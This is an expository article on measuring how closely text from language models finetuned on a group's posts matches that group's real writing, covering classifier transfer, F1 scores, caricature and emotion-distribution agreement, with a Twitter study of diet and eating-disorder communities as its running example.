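# Measuring How Closely a Finetuned Language Model Matches a Group's Own Writing

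## What is compared when a model is said to write like a group?

Researchers in computational social science train language models on the posts of a particular group, such as the members of a Reddit forum or the supporters of a political party, so that the models produce text like the group's own. There is no single correct next post in a dieting forum, for example, so researchers cannot check each generated text against a correct answer. Instead, they usually compare a large collection of generated texts (the generated corpus) as a whole with a large collection of real posts (the human corpus). There are several ways to measure the difference between the two, and they do not always give consistent results.

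### Finetuned models and their baselines

A language model computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) after any stretch of text. To generate text, a program draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it, and repeats. Developers first train a model on a very large, mixed body of text, and most then train it again to follow instructions and act as a helpful assistant. Finetuning is a further, much smaller round of training on text of one kind. Each step adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the training texts more probable. A model finetuned on a group's posts is more likely to use the group's vocabulary, spelling, subjects and tone, even when the prompt mentions none of them.

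A finetuned model needs a baseline to outperform. The simplest is a vanilla model, which is the same or a similar model with no training on the group's posts and no examples of them in its prompt. A prompted baseline is also a model without finetuning, but its prompt contains a description of the group or some of its posts. The distinction matters because a prompt can carry a good deal of information. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) describes five configurations for imitating social media users. The first only asks the model for a reply. The second adds a written description of the user, the third adds ten of the user's earlier replies, and the fourth adds relevant material from the user's past posts. The fifth finetunes the model. The first configuration is a vanilla model, and the next three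 are prompted baselines of increasing strength.

The distinction between a vanilla model and a prompted baseline is not always clear in practice. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (Münker, Schwager and colleagues, 2026) compared human replies on X with replies from a finetuned model and from the same model without finetuning. Both versions had three of the user's earlier exchanges in the prompt, so the model without finetuning was a prompted baseline. *RedditPersona* (Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues, 2026) used an unmodified model as a baseline in a study of 112 Reddit forums. This is about as close to a vanilla model as a reply task allows, but the model still had to answer a real thread, which is a small sample of how the community writes.

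### One text or a distribution of texts

One way to test a model is to show people a generated post and ask whether it sounds human, or whether it sounds like the group. Pagan and colleagues call such judgments blunt and unreliable, since readers routinely miss small cues of style and emotion. Even sharper readers could not tell from a single post whether the model produces the same mix of posts as the group. Suppose that seven in ten posts on a forum share recipes and three in ten complain about failed diets. If a model produces only perfect recipe posts, each will pass when judged alone, even though the model never produces a complaint.

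Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, give a formal account of this. A model together with its rule for drawing tokens defines a probability distribution *Q* over texts, and human writing follows some other distribution *P*. The gap between them has two sources. In a Type I error, *Q* gives high probability to texts that people would hardly ever write, such as a post that repeats itself. In a Type II error, *Q* fails to produce texts that people do write. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, captures each error in one of its two directions:

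KL(*Q*‖*P*) = Σ *Q*(*x*) log [*Q*(*x*) / *P*(*x*)] for Type I, and KL(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) log [*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)] for Type II,

where the sums run over all possible texts *x*. A reader who looks at one generated post at a time can notice only the first error. The second is visible only in the whole collection.

Neither sum can be computed directly. Only a sample of posts is available, so the probability *P*(*x*) of a whole post is unknown, and the divergence becomes infinite if one distribution rules out a text that the other allows. Every practical test therefore replaces each text with something simpler, such as a predicted label, an emotion score or a list of numbers, and compares how these values are distributed in the two corpora. If *P* and *Q* were identical, the values would match too, apart from sampling error, so a clear mismatch is evidence that the corpora differ. A match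 shows only that this particular summary does not separate them.

Aggregate comparison can also hide failures on particular posts. *Handle with CARE* (2026), a study of how models reproduce the reactions of 207 Reddit communities, reports that gains in matching a community's overall profile largely vanished when the researchers scored the models post by post. A model may produce the right mixture of approval and anger but direct the anger at the wrong events. That would matter little for some purposes but make the model useless for others, so it helps to know what people want these models for.

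### Why researchers build models of groups

The oldest motive for training a model to write like a group is to study the group itself. In *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) finetuned one copy of GPT-2, a small early model from OpenAI, on 4.7 million tweets by Republican users and another on the same number by Democrats. They gave each model the beginning of a sentence about a politician or social group, generated 1,000 continuations, scored each as negative, neutral or positive, and took the average as the community's attitude. With the best prompt, the pair of models correctly identified which party's supporters felt more warmly in about 97% of cases, across 30 people and groups from a national survey. This was only slightly better than simpler methods. Searching the tweets for the person's surname or the group's name and averaging the sentiment of the results got 93%.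 Jiang and colleagues also warn against drawing conclusions from a single synthetic tweet rather than from statistical patterns.

Researchers who study content moderation simulate users because platforms restrict access to their data, toxic posts are fairly rare, and no one can rerun a real conversation without the moderator. Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti (2025), in *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations*, built a simulator that runs each conversation twice, once with moderation and once without, and holds everything else equal. Their agents are prompted rather than finetuned, but the realism of the text matters just as much. If simulated users are more polite than real ones, the simulated moderator has less to do, and any estimate of its effect will be wrong. Fidone and colleagues chose among three prompt templates by comparing the toxicity of the output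 with that of real Reddit comments. The Kullback-Leibler divergence was 1.37 for a template that did not mention toxic language, 0.57 for one that permitted it, and 0.07 for one that told the model to adjust toxicity to the user's profile and the conversation.

Moderation is one case of social simulation, where many artificial users interact so that researchers can watch opinions spread or groups polarise. According to a critical review of the field, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), comparison with real platform data is a common way to validate such simulations, especially those of social media. Some researchers compare the content of posts, while others compare the stance of users or how fast information travels.

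Developers of AI assistants want simulated users to test their products on. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained to be a good assistant is poor at imitating a person asking for help, because it is too cooperative, too orderly, and reluctant to end the conversation. They instead finetuned models on the human side of real chat logs. When one of these models played the user in coding and mathematics conversations, the success rate of the assistant GPT-4o was 57.4%, down from 74.6% with a prompted simulator, which had made the assistant look better than it was.

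A model could imitate each of these users separately, or everybody at once. Lin and Wei (2026), in *CommunityBench*, defend modelling communities as a middle ground. They argue that single users leave too little data and that a single model of everybody erases minority norms. They also show that the task is hard for models given only a written profile. On questions built from 6,919 Reddit communities, with four options on average, the best of the 17 models they tested picked the community's preferred option about 40% of the time.

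### From surveys to text

Before researchers compared texts, they mostly compared survey answers. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, to nine models. For each question, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers with the distribution of answers in each of 60 demographic groups. Their measure counts how much probability one must move, and how many steps along the answer scale, to turn one distribution into the other, then rescales the result so that 1 means a perfect match. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group usually brought it modestly closer to that group.

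The survey method benefits from questions written by experts, and pollsters know whom they asked and can correct for underrepresented groups. But the method requires survey answers from the group being studied. Polls record respondents' party, age and religion, but seldom whether they belong to a loose cluster of Twitter accounts about dieting, and such clusters do not correspond closely to any demographic category.

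A multiple-choice answer also leaves out tone. *Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two invented statements in favour of wearing masks. One praises mask wearers for their love and respect for others, while the other mourns the lives lost because people refused to wear masks. A survey would record both as the same opinion. He, Guo and colleagues therefore had models write tweets on contested topics and compared their emotions and moral sentiments with those of real tweets by liberals and conservatives.

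Chu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, apply this argument to groups that are hard to poll. They write that surveys take money and time, and that stigma and the wish to look good to the interviewer distort answers about mental health. Comparing generated text with text that members have already written, they argue, is cheaper and scales better. They also call it unbiased, but that is too strong, because a corpus of tweets contains only what people chose to post in public, gives frequent posters more weight than quiet members, and depends on the search terms used to collect it. These biases differ from those of surveys, and people writing under a pseudonym may well be franker than people filling in a form.

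*HumanLM* (2026) raises a more basic objection to user simulators in general: most of them imitate surface patterns and language style but fail to reflect the underlying beliefs and emotions. Comparing a model's text with a group's text cannot by itself show whether the model has this problem, because both sides of the comparison contain only text.

### The six-community Twitter study

The study by Chu and colleagues is a good running example because it applies most of the usual tests to the same data and describes its design explicitly. It covers Twitter posts about dieting and body image, including posts from communities that treat eating disorders as a way of life rather than an illness.

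The researchers collected 2.6 million tweets from 557,000 users, posted between October 2022 and March 2023. Their search terms covered the vocabulary of eating-disorder communities, ordinary diet and weight-loss talk, and criticism of diet culture. They then drew a network in which each user is a point and a line joins two users who retweet each other. They used the Louvain modularity maximisation algorithm to divide the network into clusters with many lines inside them and few between them. To see what each cluster was about, they gave GPT-4 200 random posts from it and asked for a one-sentence summary. They dropped three of the 20 largest clusters as irrelevant and merged the other 17 by theme into six communities.

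| Community | What its members mostly write about | Users in its clusters | Tweets kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-eating-disorder | Body image, weight goals and food restriction, in ways that normalise disordered eating | about 84,800 | 10,000 |
| Keto and diet | Low-carbohydrate diets, recipes, metabolic health | about 34,500 | 10,000 |
| Weight loss drugs | Ozempic as a weight-loss drug, its price, shortages for diabetic patients | about 32,500 | 10,000 |
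| Anti-eating-disorder | Criticism of the pro-eating-disorder community as toxic and harmful | about 21,900 | 2,900 |
| Healthy lifestyle and weight loss | Diet plans, exercise, general wellness | about 17,600 | 10,000 |
| Body image | Body positivity, self-acceptance, fitness, modelling | about 15,500 | 3,300 |

The group that a model is said to write like is partly the researchers' construction. Two of the four clusters in the pro-eating-disorder community tweet in Spanish and Portuguese, and three of the six communities discuss keto diets. Dividing the users differently would have produced different groups. Ghaffari and colleagues divided the same Reddit users by forum, by overlap in the forums they visit, by the meaning of their posts, by a blend of the last two, and by who replies to whom. Agreement between the division by forum and each of the other four ranged from 0.32 to 0.59, on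 a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical groups.

Chu and colleagues cleaned the tweets, used an automatic quality filter to select at most 10,000 per community, and turned each selected tweet into a training example. Each example paired an instruction drawn at random from a pool of 20, such as "What would you tweet?", with the unaltered tweet as the response. They added 52,000 general instructions with answers from Alpaca, a public collection, so that the model could still do things other than tweet. Earlier finetuned models, such as those of Jiang and colleagues, could continue a sentence but not reliably follow an instruction. Chu and colleagues then finetuned Meta's Llama-3 separately for each community, with three passes through the data.

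Even in the four communities with 10,000 tweets, the group's own writing makes up only about 16% of the training examples, and for the anti-eating-disorder community it is about 5%. If the output still takes on the group's manner, a small share of the examples was enough to produce that effect.

The researchers asked each finetuned model for 1,000 tweets on each of 27 topics, including weight-loss drugs, exercise and particular eating disorders. After removing duplicates, incoherent output and near-copies of the training tweets, they sampled 6,000 tweets per community. The human tweets seldom mention these topics by name, largely because cleaning had removed the hashtags in which the words usually occur. Chu and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since the model has to extrapolate rather than repeat. But the human tweets were not written in response to the 27 topics, so some of the measured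 distance between the human and generated tweets may come from differences in subject matter alone.

Chu and colleagues compare finetuning with a prompted baseline, which is Llama-3 without finetuning. The baseline's prompt contains 250 tweets from the community, each cut off at 20 tokens, and an instruction to learn the community's ideas and mindset from them and then tweet about the topic. The prompt therefore includes up to 5,000 tokens of the group's own words, which a vanilla model doesn't get, so beating this baseline should be harder and more interesting.

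The prompt could have been better, though, because nearly all of its 250 examples were random tweets introduced as tweets about the topic. The researchers preferred tweets that contained the topic word and filled the remaining places at random, but no topic word occurs in more than 24 tweets of any one community, and most occur in none. The study also did not include an untouched (vanilla) model, so we cannot tell how much of the distance from that model to the group the 250 examples had already covered.

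For each community there are now three corpora: the human tweets *H*, the tweets *F* from the finetuned model, and the tweets *B* from the prompted baseline. The claim under test is that

*d*(*H*, *F*) < *d*(*H*, *B*)

for any reasonable measure of distance *d*. In words, the finetuned tweets lie nearer to the human ones than the prompted tweets do. The mismatch of topics does little damage to this claim, because *F* and *B* answer the same 27 questions. The claim is also purely comparative. It could be true while both generated corpora are far from the human one. To say that *F* is close in any absolute sense, one would need a human-human floor, meaning the distance between two separate samples of the group's own posts.

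Researchers have filled in *d* in several ways, and most of them fall into a handful of families:

- A community-origin classifier, trained on human posts to tell which community a post came from, sorts the generated posts; the better it does, the more of the group's distinguishing marks they carry.
- Emotion and toxicity classifiers score every text, and the researcher compares the spread of scores in the two corpora.
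- An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts lie close together, and a formula such as the Fréchet distance measures the gap between the two clouds of points.
- A discriminator, trained to separate human from generated text, shows by its accuracy how much difference remains.
- Word-level measures compare vocabulary, or ask how probable the finetuned model finds real posts that it has not seen.
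- People who know the group judge which of two generated posts fits it better, or label the kinds of harm that the posts contain.

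## Does a classifier trained on the group's own posts recognise the generated ones?

A community-origin classifier predicts which forum a post came from, as a regular reader of several forums often can. In classifier transfer, researchers apply the classifier to a model's posts and check whether it assigns them to the community the model imitates.

### Classifier transfer step by step

1. Collect human posts from several communities, label each with its community, and train the classifier on most of them.
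2. Run the classifier on the human posts left out of training. The share it labels correctly is the human rate.
3. Run the same classifier, without any changes, on generated posts. The correct label is now the community whose model wrote the post.
4. Compare the success rate on generated posts with the human rate, and the rate for the finetuned model with the rate for a baseline.

The human rate is essential because members of two keto forums may write so similarly that no classifier can separate their real posts. In that case, a low score on generated posts is not evidence against the model.

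To train and test their classifier, Chu and colleagues used 18,000 human tweets from their six diet and body-image communities, holding out 5% (about 900) for testing. They gave the classifier the six community names and instructed it to say which one a tweet belonged to. Its accuracy on the held-out human tweets was 0.74. On generated tweets, its F1 score (explained below) was 0.53 for the finetuned models and 0.40 for the prompted baseline. An earlier version of the study had reported F1 scores of 0.75 and 0.59, respectively. Guessing at random among six equally large communities would give about 0.17.

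Both sets of generated tweets therefore have some of the features that distinguish the communities, and the finetuned set has more of them. If 0.17 counts as no resemblance and 0.74 as the human level, the finetuned tweets get about 63% of the way and the prompted ones about 41%. With 6,000 generated tweets per community, sampling error is too small to explain the difference. Repeating the finetuning could still produce somewhat different models and scores.

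### Accuracy, F1 and the confusion matrix

Accuracy is the share of all posts that receive the right label. F1 starts from two numbers for each community. For keto, recall is the share of the keto model's posts that the classifier labels as keto, and precision is the share of posts labelled keto that the keto model really wrote. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

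A community's F1 score is high only if the classifier's precision and recall for that community are both high. Researchers often average the F1 scores of all the communities to get a single figure. With six communities that have equal numbers of posts, a classifier that labelled every post as keto would have an accuracy of 0.17 but an average F1 of only 0.05, because its F1 for the other five would be zero.

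Accuracy and F1 can differ even when the communities are equally large, so the drop from 0.74 (accuracy) to 0.53 (F1) is between two slightly different scales. The comparison between 0.53 and 0.40 does not have this problem.

Unlike either measure, a confusion matrix shows which communities the classifier mixes up. It has a row for each true community and a column for each label, and each cell counts the posts with that combination. The example below uses invented numbers for three models that each write 100 posts.

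| The model imitates | Labelled pro-eating-disorder | Labelled anti-eating-disorder | Labelled keto | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-eating-disorder | 90 | 5 | 5 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Anti-eating-disorder | 85 | 10 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Keto | 10 | 10 | 80 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

The accuracy here is 0.60 and the average F1 is 0.54. Three other, mediocre models could reach the same accuracy with 60 correct labels each and evenly spread errors. In the table, two models do well, while the third writes like the people its community criticises. This kind of confusion is plausible in the Twitter data because both communities use the word "edtwt" (eating-disorder Twitter), one to name itself and the other to refer to the people it criticises. Chu and colleagues give no confusion matrix, so readers can't check whether it happened.

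Some studies report results for each community. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026), a study of AI agents that post on the platform Moltbook, gives a separate F1 for each and treats a low value as a sign that the community is hard to distinguish from the others. Communities with related topics can have a lot in common. The study's lists of 15 typical words for its consciousness and philosophy communities share four: agency, identity, mind and qualia.

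### Why the target is the human rate

A high score shows only that the generated posts contain cues that set the community apart. The posts may still be quite untypical of what members write, so a higher score does not necessarily mean a closer match.

Suppose each of six communities has a catchphrase that appears in 10% of its members' posts and nowhere else, such as "keto on" in the keto community. Out of 100 unseen human posts from the keto community, the classifier labels 74 correctly, 10 because of the catchphrase and 64 because of weaker cues such as recipes. The other 26, perhaps jokes about Mondays, could have come from any of the communities. Now suppose a finetuned model writes "keto on" in every post and little else. The classifier recognises 100% of its output, compared with 74% of the human posts, even though 90% of real posts don't contain the phrase and the model never jokes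 about Mondays as real members do.

A perfect imitation of the community would include the same share of posts that don't reveal which community they came from, so the classifier would recognise about 74% of it. The target is therefore the human rate, and a score well above or well below it equally suggests a mismatch. Hitting the target doesn't prove a match, because a model that wrote "keto on" in 74% of its posts and random chatter in the rest would also score 74%.

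The finetuned Twitter models average 0.53, which is below the human rate. This may be because they have only partly picked up each community's voice, or because of the choice of topics. Human tweets from the six communities differ in subject, so a classifier can identify many of them from words such as "carbs" or "Ozempic" while learning little about tone or attitude. If each model wrote about its own community's favourite subject, it could score highly just by using these keywords.

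Chu and colleagues largely closed this shortcut by requesting tweets on the same 27 topics from every model. A classifier that responded only to the assigned topic would label every tweet about Wegovy, a weight-loss drug, as coming from the weight-loss-drug community. It would be right for one in six of those tweets, and the same holds for every other topic, so its accuracy would be 0.17. Scores of 0.40 and 0.53 must come from something other than the assigned topic, provided that filtering left the topics about equally common in each corpus. Subject matter may still explain part of these scores, because models do not always keep to the topic. When the prompted baseline was given Wegovy as a topic, one of its tweets was "what is the best diet for weight loss?" If a model drifts back to its community's usual subjects, the classifier can use their keywords again.

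The shared topics also make the generated tweets harder to classify than the human ones. The finetuned body-image model, asked about extreme diets, wrote a proud tweet about being "down to 15 stone 12". That would suit the weight-loss community at least as well, but a real member of the body-image community might have written something similar on that topic. The fairest benchmark would be the classifier's success on human tweets about the same 27 topics, but the human corpus contains hardly any. An easier check would be to delete the topic words from all texts and measure how far each score falls.

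### Caricature

The model that always writes "keto on" is a simple case of caricature. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) defines caricature by two criteria. The text must individuate, which means it differs recognisably from what the model writes for an unspecified person. It must also exaggerate, which means the defining traits of the persona (the kind of person the model has to imitate) crowd out a real response to the topic. In one example, GPT-4 wrote mainly about identity when asked to write about computers and electronics as a nonbinary person, but wrote about the electronics when asked to write as "a person".

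To measure individuation, Cheng and colleagues generated 100 texts for a persona and 100 for the unspecified person on the same topic, and trained a classifier to separate the two sets. Being recognisable counts as success in classifier transfer, but here it is the first condition for a particular kind of failure.

Exaggeration takes more work. The researchers also had the model write as the persona with no topic at all. They found the words that distinguish these texts from those of the unspecified person on the topic, and used embeddings of the words to draw a line from "typical of the topic" to "typical of the persona". They then measured how far along this line the persona's texts on the topic lie:

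exaggeration = [*s*(persona, topic) − *s*(anyone, topic)] / [*s*(persona, no topic) − *s*(anyone, topic)]

Here *s* is the average cosine similarity between a set of texts and the line, which measures how closely their directions agree. The score is 0 if the persona's texts align no more closely with the persona than anyone's texts on the topic do, and 1 if they align as closely as they would with no topic.

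Cheng and colleagues tested 15 personas on general and specific versions of 30 subjects. In simulated forum comments, the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas had the highest exaggeration scores. General topics produced more caricature than specific ones, and health produced the most. Personas with low scores could still be stereotyped. For example, the simulated women scored low, but one of them was delighted with her new vacuum cleaner.

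This calculation uses only text from the model, which is a serious limitation for studying real communities. Members of a keto forum may really bring every conversation back to keto, and a model that imitated them accurately would then get a high exaggeration score. Distinguishing accurate imitation from exaggeration requires the human corpus.

*Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) compared political replies by prompted models with those of real users. Partisan hashtags such as #MAGA appeared up to 10 to 15 times as often in the generated text, and the rainbow emoji appeared nearly 20 times as often in tweets by one model, DeepSeek. The excess was greater when the prompt contained examples of the user's posts, so any prompted baseline built on examples could have the same problem. A classifier trained on real partisans' posts could presumably label such tweets very easily.

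Finetuned models can still overuse a group's typical words. *When Detection Fails* (2025) found that models finetuned on tweets swore about as often as people do, but that the Llama models used more internet slang than people. They used "ppl" and "omg" far more often than the human tweets did, and "lol" and "u" less often. Finetuned GPT-4o used less slang than people. The same model can therefore match a group's frequency for one kind of word but not for another.

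Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, traced some exaggeration to particular sentences in the prompt. They built personas from a US election survey in which people rate parties and public figures from 0 to 100. A rating of 90 or more became "You love X", and a rating of 10 or less put X on a list of things the persona hates. With the full persona, the gap between a simulated person's ratings of the two parties was on average 15 points wider than in the survey. Deleting the love and hate statements brought the gap down to the survey value, but the simulated partisans still attributed every good trait to their own party and every bad one to the other. That changed only when the researchers also deleted the statement of party identity.

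The exaggeration carried over into a simulated social network, where agents with full personas formed almost no ties across party lines, compared with about a fifth of ties among US legislators on Twitter. After the deletions, the simulated networks came closer to the real ones, but no version matched all the benchmarks. A model finetuned on posts has no such sentences in its prompt, so this particular cause would not apply to it.

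The opposite fault, flattening, makes groups too similar. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, measure both faults on one scale. For each survey question, they compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how far two probability distributions differ, between each country's distribution of answers and the average of all countries. They average these divergences and divide the average for simulated respondents by the average for real ones. A score below 100% means the simulation flattens the differences between countries, and a score above 100% means it exaggerates them. Models given only a respondent's country scored between 184% and 501%. Models given long, detailed personas scored between 14% and 59%, although their answers were usually the closest to each country's real answers.

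These are survey answers rather than posts, but the same reasoning applies. A recognition rate above the human one suggests caricature, and a rate below it, such as 0.53 against 0.74, suggests flattening. An average can hide both if the model caricatures some communities and flattens others. Classifier transfer can detect when two groups are swapped, whereas Chae and colleagues note that two countries could swap places without changing their score. If a keto model and an anti-eating-disorder model swapped styles, the classifier would mislabel their posts and the score would fall sharply.

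### Training on generated posts and testing on human ones

The procedure also works in reverse, with the classifier trained on generated posts, labelled by the community each model imitates, and tested on human posts. In the catchphrase example, the classifier would be trained only on catchphrases. It would recognise the 10% of human posts that contain one and guess the rest, so its accuracy would be 0.10 + 0.90 × 1/6 = 0.25, compared with 1.00 in the forward test of the same models. The reverse test detects missing variety because the classifier can learn only the cues that the generated posts contain.

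Both directions come from image research. In *How good is my GAN?*, Shmelkov, Schmid and Alahari (2018) named them after generative adversarial networks (GANs), a type of image generator. GAN-test, like classifier transfer, trains a classifier on real images and tests it on generated ones, and GAN-train does the reverse. They compared both scores with the accuracy of a classifier trained and tested on real images. They warned that a GAN-test score much higher than this accuracy suggests the generator has memorised training images, and that a generator which had memorised a single image perfectly would score very well on GAN-test.

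On a set of images in 100 classes, a classifier trained on real images correctly labelled 69.4% of other real images but 27.5% of those generated by PixelCNN++ (the GAN-test score). A classifier trained on the generated images correctly labelled 4.8% of real ones (the GAN-train score). Some of the generated images were recognisable, but they were too uniform to train a useful classifier.

In a more controlled experiment, Shmelkov and colleagues added slight noise to real photographs and treated them as a generator's output. When they cut the set to a random 5,000 images, the GAN-test score stayed at 95%, but the GAN-train score fell from 91% to 80%. Coarser noise, which replaced up to 20% of the pixels, cut GAN-test from 82% to 15% and barely changed GAN-train. The forward test (GAN-test) therefore responds mainly to implausible output and the reverse test (GAN-train) to missing output, which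 are roughly the Type I and Type II errors described earlier.

Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, applied the reverse test to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They note that researchers had independently discovered the idea at least four times. A classifier trained on real images got 73.1% of test images right. Accuracy fell to 42.7% when they replaced all the training images with ones from BigGAN-deep, then a leading generator. It was 54.8% with images from another generator, VQ-VAE-2, even though BigGAN-deep scored much better on the usual distance measure. Accuracy for each class also revealed classes that a generator had failed to capture, much as a confusion matrix would for communities.

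Even a perfect reverse score would not prove that the two distributions match. Ravuri and Vinyals describe a generator that produces realistic images part of the time and pure noise the rest. If the noise looks nothing like a real image, it may not affect how the classifier labels real ones. A generator that copies its training set would also get a perfect score.

Chu and colleagues report only the forward direction, but research on other text classifiers suggests the reverse score would be lower. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) found that generated and human texts were equally useful up to about 100 training examples. Beyond that, classifiers kept improving with more human examples but began to level off with generated ones. At 400 examples, the gap was up to 5% for widely used languages and up to 10% for others. A review, *Advances in Pre-trained Language Models for Domain-Specific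 Text Classification* (2025), describes research in which the gap was small for fairly objective tasks and much larger for subjective ones. Recognising a community's attitude to dieting is surely closer to the subjective end.

The limited variety of the generated texts is a likely cause. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), human texts scored 89 on a measure of diversity and generated texts scored 80. The vocabulary of the human texts also grew much faster as more text was added.

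In a reverse test on the Twitter data, the mismatch in topics could lower the score even if the generated tweets were varied enough. The finetuned models had also learned to tweet without a set topic, and tweets generated that way would be better training data for the classifier.

### An expert's choice between two tweets

Chu and colleagues also ran a human counterpart to the classifier. An annotator who knew eating-disorder communities on social media saw 300 pairs of generated tweets, 50 for each community. Each pair had one tweet from the finetuned model and one from the prompted baseline, both on the same topic. The annotator was given the community's name and chose the tweet that fitted it better, based on the use or misuse of the group's own language, references to its usual themes, capitalisation, and coherence. In an earlier version of the study, the annotator chose the finetuned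 model's tweet in 225 pairs, or 75%.

With 300 pairs, the margin of error is about five percentage points, so chance can't explain the preference. But this margin covers only the sampling of pairs. With a single annotator, there is no way to measure agreement, and another expert might give more weight to themes and less to capitalisation. The result shows that one well-informed reader, using these criteria, consistently found the finetuned tweets a better fit. Because coherence was one of the criteria, the annotator may have chosen some tweets for being more coherent rather than for resembling the community's writing.

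Caricature can also mislead human judges. Cheng and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people more readily believe stereotypes about groups they have little experience of. This is a good reason to use an expert judge, but even an expert may prefer a tweet full of the group's slang to a bland one that a member could just as easily have written.

Pairwise choices also reveal little about variety. Shmelkov and colleagues asked five people to choose the more realistic of two generated images, 100 times each. They chose the generator SNGAN over a version of WGAN-GP in 274 of 500 trials, a difference the researchers did not find statistically significant. Yet SNGAN had a GAN-train score of 45.0%, compared with 5.4% for the WGAN-GP version.

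Using language models instead of human judges allows many more comparisons. Lin and Wei had three models vote on which of two responses better suited a Reddit community. DeepSeek-R1 ranked clearly first among the 17 models tested. But it did worst of the 17 on a separate task, identifying the community from its members' preferences among several replies. It was right 29% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-4o. Lin and Wei attribute this to reasoning models' difficulty with rigid classification tasks. The gap between the two results may also mean that the judges favour fluent writing more than knowledge of the community.

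In the Twitter study, models generated both tweets in every pair, so the 225 wins out of 300 do not measure how close the finetuned tweets come to real ones. Including a real tweet in some pairs would have tested whether the annotator preferred it.

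## Do the generated posts carry the same emotions and the same toxicity?

A model can reproduce a community's vocabulary without matching its mood. A keto model might mention carbs as often as members do, for example, but sound cheerful where they sound frustrated. To check for this, researchers score the real and generated posts with ready-made emotion and toxicity classifiers and compare the results. These classifiers were trained on other people's posts, so they need no examples from the group. But they may misclassify the group's language, and their errors may differ between real and generated posts.

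### How a classifier scores emotions

Chu and colleagues used a classifier called Demux. Chochlakis, Mahajan and colleagues tested it on tweets in several languages in *Using Emotion Embeddings to Transfer Knowledge Between Emotions, Languages, and Annotation Formats* (2022). Its input is a list of emotion names followed by the post. A language model turns each token of this input into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words, so the numbers for the word "anger" change with the post. A small neural network then converts the numbers for each emotion name into a score from 0 to 1, the classifier's confidence that the post contains that emotion. The Twitter study used eleven emotions: anger, anticipation, disgust, fear, joy, love, optimism, pessimism, sadness, surprise and trust.

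Demux scores each emotion separately, so a post's eleven scores don't have to add up to 1. A tweet about fitting into an old pair of jeans might get 0.9 for joy and 0.7 for optimism. There is no score for "neutral", and a list of ingredients might get close to 0 for every emotion.

To get the emotion distribution of a whole corpus, Chu and colleagues added up the scores for each emotion over all tweets, then divided by the total for all eleven:

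share of emotion *k* = (sum of the scores for *k* over all posts) / (sum of the scores for all eleven emotions over all posts)

Some of these shares are more reliable than others. In tests by Chochlakis and colleagues, Demux had an F1 score of 0.86 for joy and 0.79 for anger, but 0.41 for pessimism and 0.10 for trust. Computing F1 requires turning each score into a yes or no, which the summing avoids, so a low F1 does not make a share worthless. But a difference in trust between two corpora deserves much less weight than a difference in joy.

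### Calculating the agreement between two corpora

Chu and colleagues measure emotional agreement as one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance between the two emotion distributions. Call the distributions *P* and *Q*, and let *M* be their average, so that each share in *M* lies halfway between the shares in *P* and *Q*. Then

agreement = 1 − √[½ KL(*P*‖*M*) + ½ KL(*Q*‖*M*)]

The expression under the root is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence introduced earlier, but compares each distribution with their average, *M*, instead of with the other distribution. This makes the result symmetric. It also keeps the result finite, because *M* gives some weight to every emotion that occurs in either corpus.

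Suppose there are only two emotions, joy and anger, with shares of (0.6, 0.4) in the human corpus and (0.4, 0.6) in the generated one. The average is (0.5, 0.5). With logarithms to base 2,

KL(*P*‖*M*) = 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.5) = 0.158 − 0.129 = 0.029 bits

KL(*Q*‖*M*) is the same by symmetry, so the divergence is 0.029, the distance is √0.029 = 0.17, and the agreement is 0.83. That seems high for two corpora in which the shares of joy and anger are swapped. The agreement also depends on the base of the logarithm. With natural logarithms, the same corpora have an agreement of 0.86, and two corpora with no emotion in common score 0.17 instead of 0. Agreement scores from different studies are therefore comparable only if the researchers used the same base.

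In practice, agreement does not fall to 0 even between corpora with opposite emotions, because classifiers tend to give every emotion at least a small score, and these scores add up over thousands of posts. For example, if every post in one corpus scores 0.9 for anger and 0.05 for each of the other ten emotions, and every post in another scores 0.9 for joy and 0.05 for the rest, their agreement is still 0.31.

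### What counts as high agreement

The number has no natural interpretation, so it needs a point of comparison. He and colleagues, who introduced the measure, used the agreement between two human groups, liberals and conservatives. They compared both groups' tweets with tweets generated by 36 models on two broad issues, COVID-19 and abortion, with 2,000 texts per topic. For nearly every model, agreement with either side was lower than agreement between the two sides.

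When asked to write about COVID-19 as a liberal or a conservative, 8 of the 12 instruction-tuned models moved closer to the group they were supposed to imitate, but nearly all remained below the yardstick. GPT-3.5 was the furthest from both groups. When GPT-3.5 and a Llama 2 model were asked about mask mandates without a persona, their posts expressed much less anger and disgust than people's posts, and much more optimism.

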